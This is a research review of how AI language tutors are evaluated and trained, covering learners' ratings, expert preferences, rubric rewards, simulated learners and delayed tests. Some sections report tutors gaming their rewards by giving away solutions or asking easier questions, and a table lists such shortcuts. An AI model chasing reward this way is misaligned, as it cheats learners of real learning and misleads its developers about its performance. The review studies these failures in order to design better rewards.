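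A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it, and a prompt doesn't help someone who has never encountered the form. A learner who dislikes a prompt may therefore be misjudging useful effort or may be right that the prompt is useless, and the rating alone can't show which.

Beginners may also be poor judges because they know too little to assess their own progress. Among the physics students, those who knew more physics beforehand were somewhat better at judging how much they had learned. If the same is true of languages, advanced learners' ratings should be a better guide than beginners'.

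More experienced students have sometimes favoured active teaching. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial in which students again tried both methods, and they felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. However, students with stronger academic records did not respond differently from the rest, which is slight evidence against that explanation. The subject or the way the sessions were run could also explain the result.

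Other classroom studies suggest that negative reactions to active teaching are common but smaller than at Harvard. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. These were ordinary courses, so they could have differed in other ways. The researchers link the negative reactions partly to how instructors run the activities.

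Ratings can also stay the same when learning improves. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two versions of a statistics workshop. Some students took part in an experiment and analysed their own class's data, while others heard about the experiment and analysed ready-made data. Students in the active version showed more knowledge and confidence, but they did not give better evaluations or report greater satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

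Students may like effortful teaching more if the instructor explains its purpose. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes describing the evidence for active learning and warning students that a class that is easy to follow can mislead them about how much they are learning. By the end of the semester, over 65% reported that their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had made them more favourable towards it. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds without the talk.

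### Expert preferences and students' gains

Expert tutors can judge teaching without relying on how it felt to be taught. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, collected experts' preferences among AI tutors and measured how much students learned from the same tutors. The 2,383 participants were preparing for questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Each took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning before the session and a second test of the same kind after it. During the hour-long session, participants worked with one of 13 AI tutors, worked with a human tutor on a video call, or watched videos unrelated to the exam.

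Students with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than those without tutoring, and students with human tutors gained 7.0 points more. Northcutt and colleagues called AI and human tutors equivalent overall, but not in the verbal part alone.

Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise comparisons of AI-written lesson plans without knowing which model wrote each one. They judged how well each plan chose, ordered and timed its topics, and whether its practice problems were accurate and suitable. Northcutt and colleagues turned these preferences into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The experts clearly preferred some models' plans to others, and rated those by Anthropic's Opus models especially highly.

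Students' learning gains did not follow the expert rankings of the tutors. Some tutors that experts ranked low still matched human tutors on this measure. Students gained an average of 16.0 points with Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, the most of the 12 tutors compared across both parts of the exam. Opus 5 ranked tenth, with an average gain of 12.6 points.

Northcutt and colleagues report no correlation between expert scores and learning gains, but this doesn't show that experts can't recognise good teaching. The 12 average gains ran from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and a test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.755). Their standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.2. If the tutors all taught about equally well, the experts had no correct ranking to find. Even if scores and gains had correlated, the gains differed too little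 for the correlation to mean much.

People can therefore strongly prefer one tutor to another without any detectable difference in learning. The same problem applies to Liu and Wu's survey, in which students preferred being given the correct form to only having the error marked.

The experts did notice some real differences between tutors. Students could dispute an answer the AI tutor had marked, and they did so less often with tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77 across 11 tutors). Accuracy surely matters in language correction too, because a learner may not realise that a correction is wrong. But in mathematics, even the most disputed tutor (GPT-5.4 mini, with about 11% of answers challenged) produced an average gain of 13.0 points across the two parts of the exam.

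Lesson plans also omit much of what happens in a session. In mathematics, students whose tutors replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems gained more. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped some tutors make up for weaker lesson plans. That explanation is doubtful, because average reply time was unrelated to average gain across the 12 tutors (rank correlation −0.01). The amount of practice may still matter, and someone who reads only a plan or a single correction can't see how much students practiced.

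Counting recommended teaching behaviours was not a reliable way to judge how much students learned either. Northcutt and colleagues used simple text rules to check transcripts for six behaviours, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. The average human session contained about 61% of them, less than the average for any AI tutor, although students of human tutors learned about as much. Only 10% of human tutors' sessions included an early request to try a problem, compared with at least 59% for every AI tutor. The human tutors talked and the AI tutors typed, so the rules may work badly on speech. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with reward models that score feedback by whether it uses approved techniques.

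Very little of this applies directly to language correction. The experts judged plans for an hour-long lesson, not replies to an error. The verbal questions tested vocabulary and reading among people who could already read and write English, and the second test came immediately after tutoring.

After each of the project's 2,139 AI sessions, and before the second test, students rated how helpful the conversation had been for their learning. Northcutt and colleagues report the average rating for each tutor, but not whether students who gave higher ratings learned more. Other researchers may be able to find out from the data they have released.

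### Finishing the task without learning from it

Developers who distrust opinions might instead record whether students use the feedback. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, did this with 10,235 programs submitted by students in an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a program failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it. The researchers used a language model to compare the program with the student's next version and judge which parts of the comment the student had used and whether they had applied them correctly.

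The course used one AI tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both were supposed to guide students without giving them the answer, but they sometimes revealed it.

| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that revealed the answer | 6.0% | 0.35% |
| Used suggestions that students applied correctly, answer revealed | 67.8% | 79.4% |
| Used suggestions that students applied correctly, answer withheld | 50.9% | 53.0% |

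Students applied more of the advice correctly when the tutor revealed the answer. Niousha and colleagues suspect that many copied it. That seems plausible, but no later test checked what the students had learned. The 79.4% figure is also uncertain because it comes from at most about 25 comments.

This finding applies fairly directly to language correction, because a learner who sees "went" above "go" can copy the correction just as easily. Counting accepted suggestions would therefore favour a tutor that supplies the answers, even if nobody asked the learners for their opinion.

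Niousha and colleagues also asked students whether the comments had helped. They received 3,869 ratings and tested how well other measures could predict them. The quality of the teaching, as judged by a language model on criteria such as locating the mistake and offering guidance, explained about 0.48% of the variation. How much of the comment students used, and how successfully, explained about 0.47%. Both figures include any difference between the two semesters, and combining all the measures raised the total only to 0.64%. (These are pseudo-R² values, which resemble a share of variation but are not quite the same.)

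Niousha and colleagues conclude that perceived helpfulness is more strongly associated with students' use of the feedback than with teaching quality. Their estimates for use were more consistent, but overall the measures of use and of teaching quality predicted the ratings equally badly. Students seemed slightly more likely to call a comment helpful if it revealed the answer, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

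The wording of the scale makes the weak results more surprising. The top rating was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed", so students were partly reporting whether their program now worked. That should strengthen the link between ratings and successful changes, but the researchers counted both ratings as "helpful", which removed the distinction between a fixed program and a partly fixed one. A scale like this is a poor way to measure whether learners found an explanation useful, because it combines that question with whether the program was fixed.

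Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, show that help with a task can even reduce learning. They gave high school pupils in Turkey GPT-4 to use while practising mathematics, either as an ordinary chatbot or in a version that gave hints designed by teachers. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice than pupils without AI, but worse once they all had to work alone. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the experiment with nearly a thousand pupils, puts this difference at 17%. The version with hints largely avoided the harm.

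That result is a good reason to distrust how well people do with help as a measure of learning, but it is a much weaker argument against giving language learners the right form. A pupil who gets the answer to a mathematics problem can skip the reasoning that the problem was meant to practise, and the answer seldom helps with the next problem. A learner who gets "went" has already tried to write the sentence, and "went" is what the learner needs to remember. Direct written correction has improved new writing in several experiments. A tutor that writes or extensively rewrites a learner's text is more like the mathematics case, because the learner can then skip the writing itself.

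Bastani and colleagues mainly compare two kinds of score, rather than scores with opinions. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* does compare opinions with performance. Trainee teachers who prepared for class with generative AI had a better attitude to learning than those who prepared by reading, but designed worse lessons. The researchers did not describe the study as a fully randomised experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A lesson plan is also a piece of work rather than a test of what someone remembers.

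### When ratings and learning agree

The physics students had to work harder in the class that taught them more. But better teaching doesn't always demand more effort, and when it doesn't, there is less reason to expect ratings to mislead. For example, adding a short explanation to a correction gives a learner more information without making the task much harder. Raters' preference for explanations may therefore be a better guide to what helps learners than their views on whether to withhold the right form. No one has tested this with language learners, but two experiments with AI tutors show that a method can be more effective than the alternative and at least as well liked.

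In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. All the students then took a test without help, and nearly all returned about a week later for another.

Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. They also enjoyed the task about 11% more. The evidence for the gain on the second test (p = 0.068) and for enjoyment (p = 0.063) is only suggestive. Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating, since students with AI access broke the rules more often on that test, but nobody broke them on the second.

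Although enjoyment and learning both rose, the students' ratings of their own knowledge hardly differed between the groups. A developer who relied on those ratings would have seen no benefit from AI, even though the enjoyment ratings favoured it. The knowledge ratings only failed to show a gain, whereas in the physics experiment students' ratings of their own learning favoured the less effective method.

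Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect more accurately than those who hadn't. After the second test, those with access guessed on average that it had raised their score by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Students without access guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. Good average guesses don't show that individuals knew how much AI had helped them, but they suggest that experience with a tutor can make expectations more realistic. If a developer hires raters who have never learned with the tool they are judging, their expectations of it may be less realistic.

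How students used AI may also have mattered. Those who had it write for them submitted essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better in the first session, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had never had access. Only 9% of AI users, probably about six people, used it this way, and they had chosen to do so.

Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards hints, explanations or their own work. These are better evidence because the researchers decided who received which approach. Two found no clear benefit. The other four found higher later scores, with gains from 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the version with hints beat the ordinary chatbot by 0.18. Steering learners away from ready answers therefore seems useful in many subjects, but the benefit varies too much to predict its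 size for verb endings.

Learning facts about gene editing is also quite different from learning to use the past tense in conversation. The other experiment is closer to corrective feedback because pupils received help straight after a specific error. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) tested 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 on a British mathematics platform. When pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, some saw a ready-made hint about their mistake and others chatted with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In others, LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching, drafted them and a human tutor approved or changed each one.

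| Questions answered correctly after help | Ready-made hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with a 95% range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. Pupils who had chatted with either kind of tutor rated their support 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.6 for pupils who saw hints. The ratings and the pupils' answers therefore both favoured tutor chats over hints, but only 27 pupils replied to the survey, so the difference in ratings could easily be chance. The survey also didn't separate LearnLM from human tutors, the comparison where a disagreement between ratings and answers would have been most interesting.

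The table also shows how much an immediate retry can exaggerate learning. Human tutoring beat hints by about 26 points when pupils retried the same question, but by less than 5 on the next topic. Some of that drop is to be expected, because a chat about one question can only help so much with a different topic. A learner who says "went" straight after a correction is like a pupil retrying the same question. Even the question on the next topic came soon after the help, so it doesn't replace a test weeks later.

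The supervising tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. All five tutors interviewed praised its questions for getting pupils to think, but said it could keep asking them for too long. About 44% of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. One tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question.

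No pupils received LearnLM's messages without supervision, so the trial can't show whether these edits improved learning. The edits may have given in to pupils who would have benefited from another question, or they may have kept pupils working who would otherwise have stopped. A language tutor faces the same uncertainty after a second or third failed prompt. At that point, a rater who prefers that the tutor give the learner "went" could be right about both the learner's patience and the teaching.

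## How should a reward model for language teaching be built?

Training a tutor on raters' preferences usually exaggerates them. If most raters like one response slightly better, the tutor can end up giving only that response, so what the reward measures matters a great deal.

### What training does to a 70% preference

Suppose raters compare an explicit correction ("Not 'go'. You should say 'went'.") with a prompt ("Yesterday I…?"), and 70% prefer the correction. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap between the two scores:

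r_E − r_P = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Here r_E is the score of the explicit correction and r_P is the score of the prompt. Developers then train the tutor to earn high scores, but subtract a penalty when its replies drift away from those it gave before. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible tutor under this arrangement uses each response in proportion to:

share before training × exp(r / β)

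If the tutor starts by using both responses equally often and β is 0.25, the odds of an explicit correction become exp(0.85 / 0.25), or about 30 to 1, so the tutor corrects explicitly 97% of the time. The raters' odds were 7 to 3, and a β of 0.25 raises those odds to the fourth power. A β of 1 would have kept the raters' 70%. Even a 55% preference becomes 69% when β is 0.25.

How much learners lose depends on which averages from Lyster and Saito's classroom review we use. In comparisons with uncorrected learners, explicit correction (0.84) and prompts (0.83) have almost equal effects, so learners lose nothing from the switch. In comparisons with the learners' own pre-tests, the effects are 0.60 for explicit correction and 1.14 for prompts, and the switch lowers the average benefit from 0.87 to about 0.62. Averaging effect sizes like this is only illustrative, because the figures come from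 different sets of studies and a learner who receives a mixture of responses may not gain the weighted average of the two.

Weights this small are normal. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 for a mathematics tutor and gave 0.5 as a common value. In theory, a 70% preference would become 84% at a weight of 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1, though training usually stops before it gets that far.

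The result also depends on how often the tutor gives prompts before training. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a paper on whether language models can replace language teachers, reports that the models tend to reformulate a learner's sentence immediately, often without first prompting the learner for the right form. If a tutor gave prompts in only 3% of its replies before training, the same training would reduce that to about 0.1%. New comparisons between the tutor's own replies would then hardly ever include a prompt, so raters couldn't correct the imbalance.

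### Choices by learners and teachers

Learners' ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but they can be too few and too similar to train on. In the online English course with like and dislike buttons, students rated few of the comments they viewed, and nearly all of their ratings were likes. None of the tutors described below were trained on learners' own ratings.

In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) tried using teachers' choices as preference data in a university probability course with about 300 students a term. For each answer being marked, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a much smaller model they were training. The assistant could choose one, edit one or write a new comment. A chosen comment counted as better than the other suggestion, and an edited or new comment counted as better than both.

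After each assignment, the researchers retrained the small model on an average of 1,408 pairs, which took about seven hours on three graphics processors. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model from the pairs without training a separate reward model. This method has a weight β that works in the same way, so it can exaggerate preferences too.

Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing their source. They preferred the trained model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and rejected both in the remaining cases. During actual marking, however, the assistants wrote their own comments between 49% and 71% of the time in the four rounds without technical problems. Letting teachers write their own comments is a strength of the method, because they could show that they preferred something neither model had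 offered.

The blind comparison shows that the model learned what the staff of this course like, which was the aim, but Woodrow and colleagues did not test whether students learned more. An automatic check also gives some reason for caution, because it found suggestions for improvement in only 16% of the trained model's comments, compared with 32% of the teachers'. It found a positive tone in 99% of the model's comments and 93% of the teachers'. However, the evaluators who preferred the model praised its suggestions, so the check may have missed some.

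A language school could use the same method when teachers mark essays. Teachers who find explanations too slow to write could choose ready-made ones.

### Rubrics based on research

A rubric can reward good teaching moves that raters might overlook. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, built one from 260 real English lessons held by text chat, with two teachers and 13 learners. They sorted the teachers' replies into 13 strategies, such as giving a hint, pointing out an error, supplying the right form and simply acknowledging what the learner said. They first trained a small language model to imitate the teachers. Then they had it write several replies to each learner and used another language model to score them. In simplified form, the reward was:

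reward = average quality + smaller bonuses − 1 if the reply helps too much − 1 if it is off-task

Average quality is a score from 0 to 1 that covers five things: the choice of teaching move, how much work the reply leaves to the learner, accurate English, tone and brevity. Helping too much therefore lowers the reward as much as falling from the best to the worst score on all five. The judging model was also given the real teacher's response, so it could identify cases where direct correction was appropriate.

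Training raised the tutor's quality score on 78 moments from real lessons from 0.63 to 0.83 and cut the share of replies that helped too much from 35% to 3%. The test used almost the same rubric as the training, so these gains mainly show that the training worked as intended. The tutor scored slightly higher overall than much larger models because it left more work to the learner and was briefer. But five of those models were better at choosing the right teaching move, the quality closest to deciding between a recast, a prompt and a correction.

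Yang and colleagues also had 50 learners chat with four tutors without telling them which was which. The learners rated the trained tutor 5.54 out of 7, the same model before training 5.15, and two larger models 5.47 and 5.45. A tutor that gives away fewer answers can therefore be at least as popular as one that gives away more. However, the learners were rating how well each tutor guided, supported and encouraged them and helped them correct themselves. They may have answered differently if asked which tutor they enjoyed.

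Rubrics differ on whether giving the answer is a fault. In *Reinforcement Learning for Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2025) trained, without human ratings, small models that a school could run on its own computers. Their reward gives 0.10 out of 1 for concealing the solution, so an otherwise perfect reply that reveals it still scores 0.90. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle language teaching, gives the same 8 points whether feedback includes explanations, models or hints. It gives 6 points for mentioning something the learner did well, and only 5 for limiting feedback to what matters most for the learner and goal.

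The research on corrections doesn't settle which of these weightings is right. A rubric "based on research" still depends heavily on the opinions of the people who write it, and they should say which weights have evidence behind them.

### Simulated learners and the next reply

Other developers reward a tutor for what a student does after receiving help. Testing tutors with real students is slow and expensive, so most of this work uses a language model as the student.

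*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that discussed mathematics problems with a simulated student, who then tried to solve them. The tutor received a higher reward when the student succeeded, and a penalty if any of several automatic judgements rejected the conversation for revealing the solution or being unhelpful. Without that penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. The student could still see the conversation when solving the problem, so the success rate measures something closer to repair after a correction than to learning. The researchers acknowledge that the true measure would be a delayed test of transfer.

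*Closing the Loop* (Nair, Tan and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for economics essays. They trained one language model to revise essays the way students had, and another to write comments that led to better simulated revisions. After one round of training, essays revised with these comments scored about 80 out of 100, compared with 77 for comments from GPT-4. But a model trained only to imitate other students' comments reached 79.4, so the simulated revisions added very little.

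As training went on, the comments contained less praise and, in general, more ready-made solutions. Nair and colleagues note that the drop in praise fits earlier research in which praise had little effect on performance. It may also reflect a limit of the simulation, because a simulated student always revises the essay, so training can't reward praise for keeping a discouraged student at work. Real students also followed the comments more closely than simulated ones. In ten essays checked by hand, they made an average of 4.5 requested changes, while the simulated students made between 1.1 and 3.6.

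Language learners may be especially hard to simulate. A model playing a beginner who has never seen the word "went" was trained on countless examples of it, so it may answer a prompt correctly when a real beginner couldn't. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists such leaked knowledge, along with fake confusion, among the main hazards of simulated students.

A small model trained from scratch would have less knowledge to leak. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) describes a model trained first on speech addressed to children, and then with a reward based on how caregivers respond to children's speech. This allows a controlled comparison of several kinds of feedback. But the model learns a first language, and its reward is a single number, whereas a recast also gives the learner the correct form.

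Scarlatos and colleagues trained a tutor using a reward that averaged a rubric score with a model's estimate of how likely the student was to answer the tutor's next question correctly. The predicted success rate was 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors, while the trained tutor and GPT-4o had almost identical rubric scores.

The tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. When a student couldn't work out the profit on a batch of strawberries, it asked them to divide 50 by 2. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but the tutor would earn reward for it even when the student was ready for something harder. No real students took part. Two people who ranked the replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer barely agreed (0.06, where 0 is chance).

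In language tutoring, a learner's success on the next turn shows only repair, which is the learner's immediate correction of an error after feedback. The tutor could raise the success rate by asking "Is it 'goed' or 'went'?" or by moving the conversation into the present tense.

### Tests taken later without help

Evidence from later tests is rare. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that ten measured how much people learned. Only one tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material.

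The best example of what such a test can add comes from a programming course. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month trial in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same AI tutor. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm used their conversations with the tutor and their code attempts to choose the difficulty of each exercise. The rest did the exercises in a fixed order. At the end, 770 students sat a written exam without devices, and those with personalised exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The difference was 0.22 among beginners and almost zero among students with some experience.

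The algorithm worked from a running estimate of what each student knew, rather than using exam scores as the reward. The researchers used the exam afterwards to check whether the algorithm's choices had helped. This seems more practical than training on delayed tests alone, because each student has only one exam score, which comes after hundreds of replies and doesn't show which of them helped. In five months, this trial produced fewer exam scores than the number of pairs Woodrow and colleagues collected from a typical assignment.

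| Source of the reward | Main cost | How a tutor could score well without teaching more |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' choices | Very little, but few learners respond | Praise learners and let errors pass |
| Teachers' choices | Teachers' time, unless they choose while marking | Copy the staff's style |
| Rubrics | Experts' time and a judging model | Use phrases the judging model associates with good teaching |
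| Simulated learners | Computing, with eight conversations per problem for Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Give away answers or exploit flaws in the simulation |
| The learner's next reply | Records of many conversations | Ask easier questions |
| Later tests without help | Months of work with hundreds of learners | Teach only what the test covers, or lose weaker learners before it |

### Why one ranking of corrections isn't enough

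If a developer used averages from classroom research as the scores instead of asking raters, the tutor would depend heavily on which averages the developer chose, and it would not adapt to the learner. If the tutor starts by using each type of feedback equally and the weight is 0.25, the averages from Lyster and Saito's comparison with uncorrected learners would produce a tutor that uses prompts and explicit corrections about equally. The averages from the same review's comparison with pre-tests would produce one that uses prompts 90% of the time.

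The best response depends on whether the learner has already encountered the form, whether a rule covers the error, and the purpose of the lesson. Yang and colleagues designed their categories so that the same wrong answer can call for a hint or a direct correction, depending on the learner's level and the help already given. The mathematics annotators in Petukhova and Kochmar's project also preferred a full solution once hints had failed.

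Without this information, even perfect judgements can train a bad tutor. Suppose raters always choose explicit correction when the form is new to the learner and a prompt when the learner has been taught it, and 70% of the errors they judge involve new forms. If the data don't record what each learner knew, these judgements look the same as the 70% preference in the first example. Training would then produce a tutor that corrects 97% of errors explicitly, including nearly all of those for which every rater wanted a prompt.

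### What the raters and the model need to know

With the missing fact in the data, the reward model can give the same reply a high score for one learner and a low score for another. For "Yesterday I go to the cinema", these facts could change the best reply:

| Information | How it could change the reply | Where a tutor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the learner has been taught "went" or used it before | Prompt if so, otherwise supply it | Earlier lessons and writing |
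| What help the learner has already had | Supply the form after a failed prompt | The conversation so far |
| The goal of the activity | Correct the form now, later or not at all | The lesson plan |
| The learner's level and first language | Make an explanation simpler, or translate it | A placement test or profile |
| Whether the learner will try again | A hint is more useful if there is a second attempt | The design of the exercise |

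Coyne and colleagues explain that they prefer hints partly because they assume learners may try again after receiving feedback. A hint is less useful to a learner who reads it once and doesn't try again.

Raters should see the same information that the tutor will have. If raters are told that a learner has been taught "went" but the tutor isn't, the tutor can only learn an average of their choices across learners who have and haven't been taught it. Yang and colleagues gave their tutor the conversation, the learner's overall level and the level of the task, but no record of which forms the learner had already met, so it could look for clues about this only in the current lesson.

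Supplying the information doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 20 estimated what the learner knew and 14 used the estimate to choose what to do next. They also describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou in which language models responded only weakly to information about students' errors and knowledge. A developer can easily check a reward model for this by taking one error and two possible replies, changing the learner's description from "has never met this form" to "practised this form last week", and seeing whether the preferred reply changes. If the preference hardly ever changes across repeated tests, the model has probably learned a fixed ranking.

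### How much learners' satisfaction should count

The reward model should give some weight to learners' satisfaction because a correction can't teach someone who ignores it. Suppose prompts produce a gain of 0.60 standard deviations in learners who respond to them, but only 60% do, while explicit corrections produce a gain of 0.45 in learners who read them, and 90% do. The average gain across all learners is then 0.36 with prompts and about 0.41 with explicit corrections, so explicit corrections teach more overall even though prompts work better for the learners who respond to them.

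The Taipei trial gives some support for this. Students with the personalised exercises completed no more problems than the others, but they spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly all the gain. They warn that the estimate may not be causal, because they did not assign engagement at random. Engagement also differs from satisfaction, since people can work hard at something they don't enjoy.

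If researchers tested everyone who started a course, including those who quit, the average learning gain would already reflect the harm done by feedback that annoys learners. Adding satisfaction to the reward would then count that harm twice. Most developers don't have such tests, though, and they need a warning before learners leave.

The simplest way to include satisfaction is a weighted sum, in which the reward is a multiple of the learning gain plus the share of satisfied learners. Another is to set a minimum, so that the developer looks for the largest gain among tutors that satisfy enough people. These invented figures show how the two can differ:

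| Tutor | Average gain | Satisfied learners | Sum, equal weights | Sum, learning counts double | Sum, learning counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for nearly every error | 0.60 | 55% | 1.15 | 1.75 | 2.35 |
| Response chosen to suit the learner | 0.52 | 75% | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.31 |
| Answers with plenty of praise | 0.35 | 95% | 1.30 | 1.65 | 2.00 |

If learning and satisfaction have equal weights, the tutor that teaches least scores highest. The second tutor scores highest if the weight of learning is doubled, and the first if it is tripled. No one has a good reason to choose one of these weights over another, because the choice depends on how many satisfied learners should count as much as one standard deviation of learning. Requiring at least 70% of learners to be satisfied selects the second tutor. It also stops the developer from sacrificing learning to increase satisfaction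 once that minimum is met.

Choosing the minimum still requires judgement, since a minimum of 50% would select the first tutor and one of 80% would select the third. But a developer can base the choice on evidence, such as the level of satisfaction below which learners start to leave. The minimum should apply separately to groups such as beginners, because a good average can hide an unhappy group. In training, the developer can raise the weight on satisfaction whenever satisfaction falls below the minimum, and reduce the weight to zero when satisfaction is well above it.

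Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compared a weighted penalty with a stricter rule, though they applied both to teaching quality, not satisfaction. With a weighted penalty of 1, a rejected conversation could earn the same reward as an accepted one, if the simulated student always succeeded after the rejected conversation and always failed after the accepted one. Under the stricter rule, every rejected conversation earned −1, however well the student did.

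| Version | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, penalty of 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| Weighted, penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Strict rule, penalty of 1 | 12.6 points | 5.3% |
| Strict rule, tutor plans before replying | 20.5 points | 6.9% |

The strict rule prevented more leaks than a weighted penalty of the same size, but a heavier weighted penalty prevented as many and reduced success less. The comparison is imprecise because chance differences between training runs are probably large: a penalty of 0.75 led to fewer leaks (10.6%) than a penalty of 1. Still, the result is a reason not to apply a minimum too rigidly. It makes sense to apply a minimum for satisfaction to a learner's experience over several weeks, since even a good tutor will sometimes give corrections that people dislike.

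A sensible reward model would reject replies with false corrections, because no amount of satisfaction makes up for teaching someone the wrong form. It would score the remaining replies by how much they are likely to help the particular learner later, while keeping satisfaction above a minimum. Predicting later learning is the difficult part, and the predictions need to be tested on real learners.

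### Testing a reward model on later learning

An experiment could check the reward model before anyone trains a tutor with it. Researchers would first freeze the model so that they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. They would then recruit several hundred learners of English and give each a pre-test on a few forms, such as the regular past tense, articles and conditionals, to see which ones they already partly knew.

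For each learner and grammatical form, a computer would choose at random between prompts, explicit corrections and no correction. One learner might receive prompts for every past tense error and explicit corrections for every article error over six weeks. The type of response would stay the same for each form because a single reply is unlikely to have a measurable effect. Learners who couldn't answer a prompt would then get the correct answer, so that the experiment tested prompts as a sensible teacher would use them.

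Four weeks after the last lesson, all learners, including those who had stopped using the tutor, would write and speak about new topics without help. Assessors would score the forms without knowing which corrections each learner had received. A random half of the learners could also take a test the day after the last lesson, to show whether the ranking changes with time. Comparing the two halves' scores at four weeks would show whether the early test itself had helped.

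The researchers would then group the cases by how much more reward the model gave to prompts than to explicit corrections. Because the type of feedback was assigned at random within each group, they could fairly compare the later scores of learners who received prompts and learners who received corrections. If the model is a good guide, learners should score higher after whichever type it rewards more. If the difference in learning is the same in every group, the model's rewards don't show when each type is appropriate, however well they predict raters' choices. The same learners and teachers could also give their own preferences, with and without the information about what the learner knew, and the researchers could test those in the same way.

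A model that passed would need a second trial, because training a tutor with it can expose weaknesses that ordinary replies don't reveal. This trial would randomly assign new learners to a tutor trained on raters' preferences or one trained with the tested reward model. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 learners in each group, or roughly half that if a pre-test predicted the final scores well. The tutoring would be cheap. In the exam-preparation experiment by Northcutt and colleagues, one AI tutor that matched human tutors cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. Most of the budget would go on finding learners and persuading them to come back for the test.

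If learners gained more with the second tutor, relying on raters' preferences would be reducing how much they learn, and the researchers would know roughly by how much. If a slightly larger trial ruled out a difference of 0.2, a developer could reasonably keep using the cheaper preferences for similar learners and errors.
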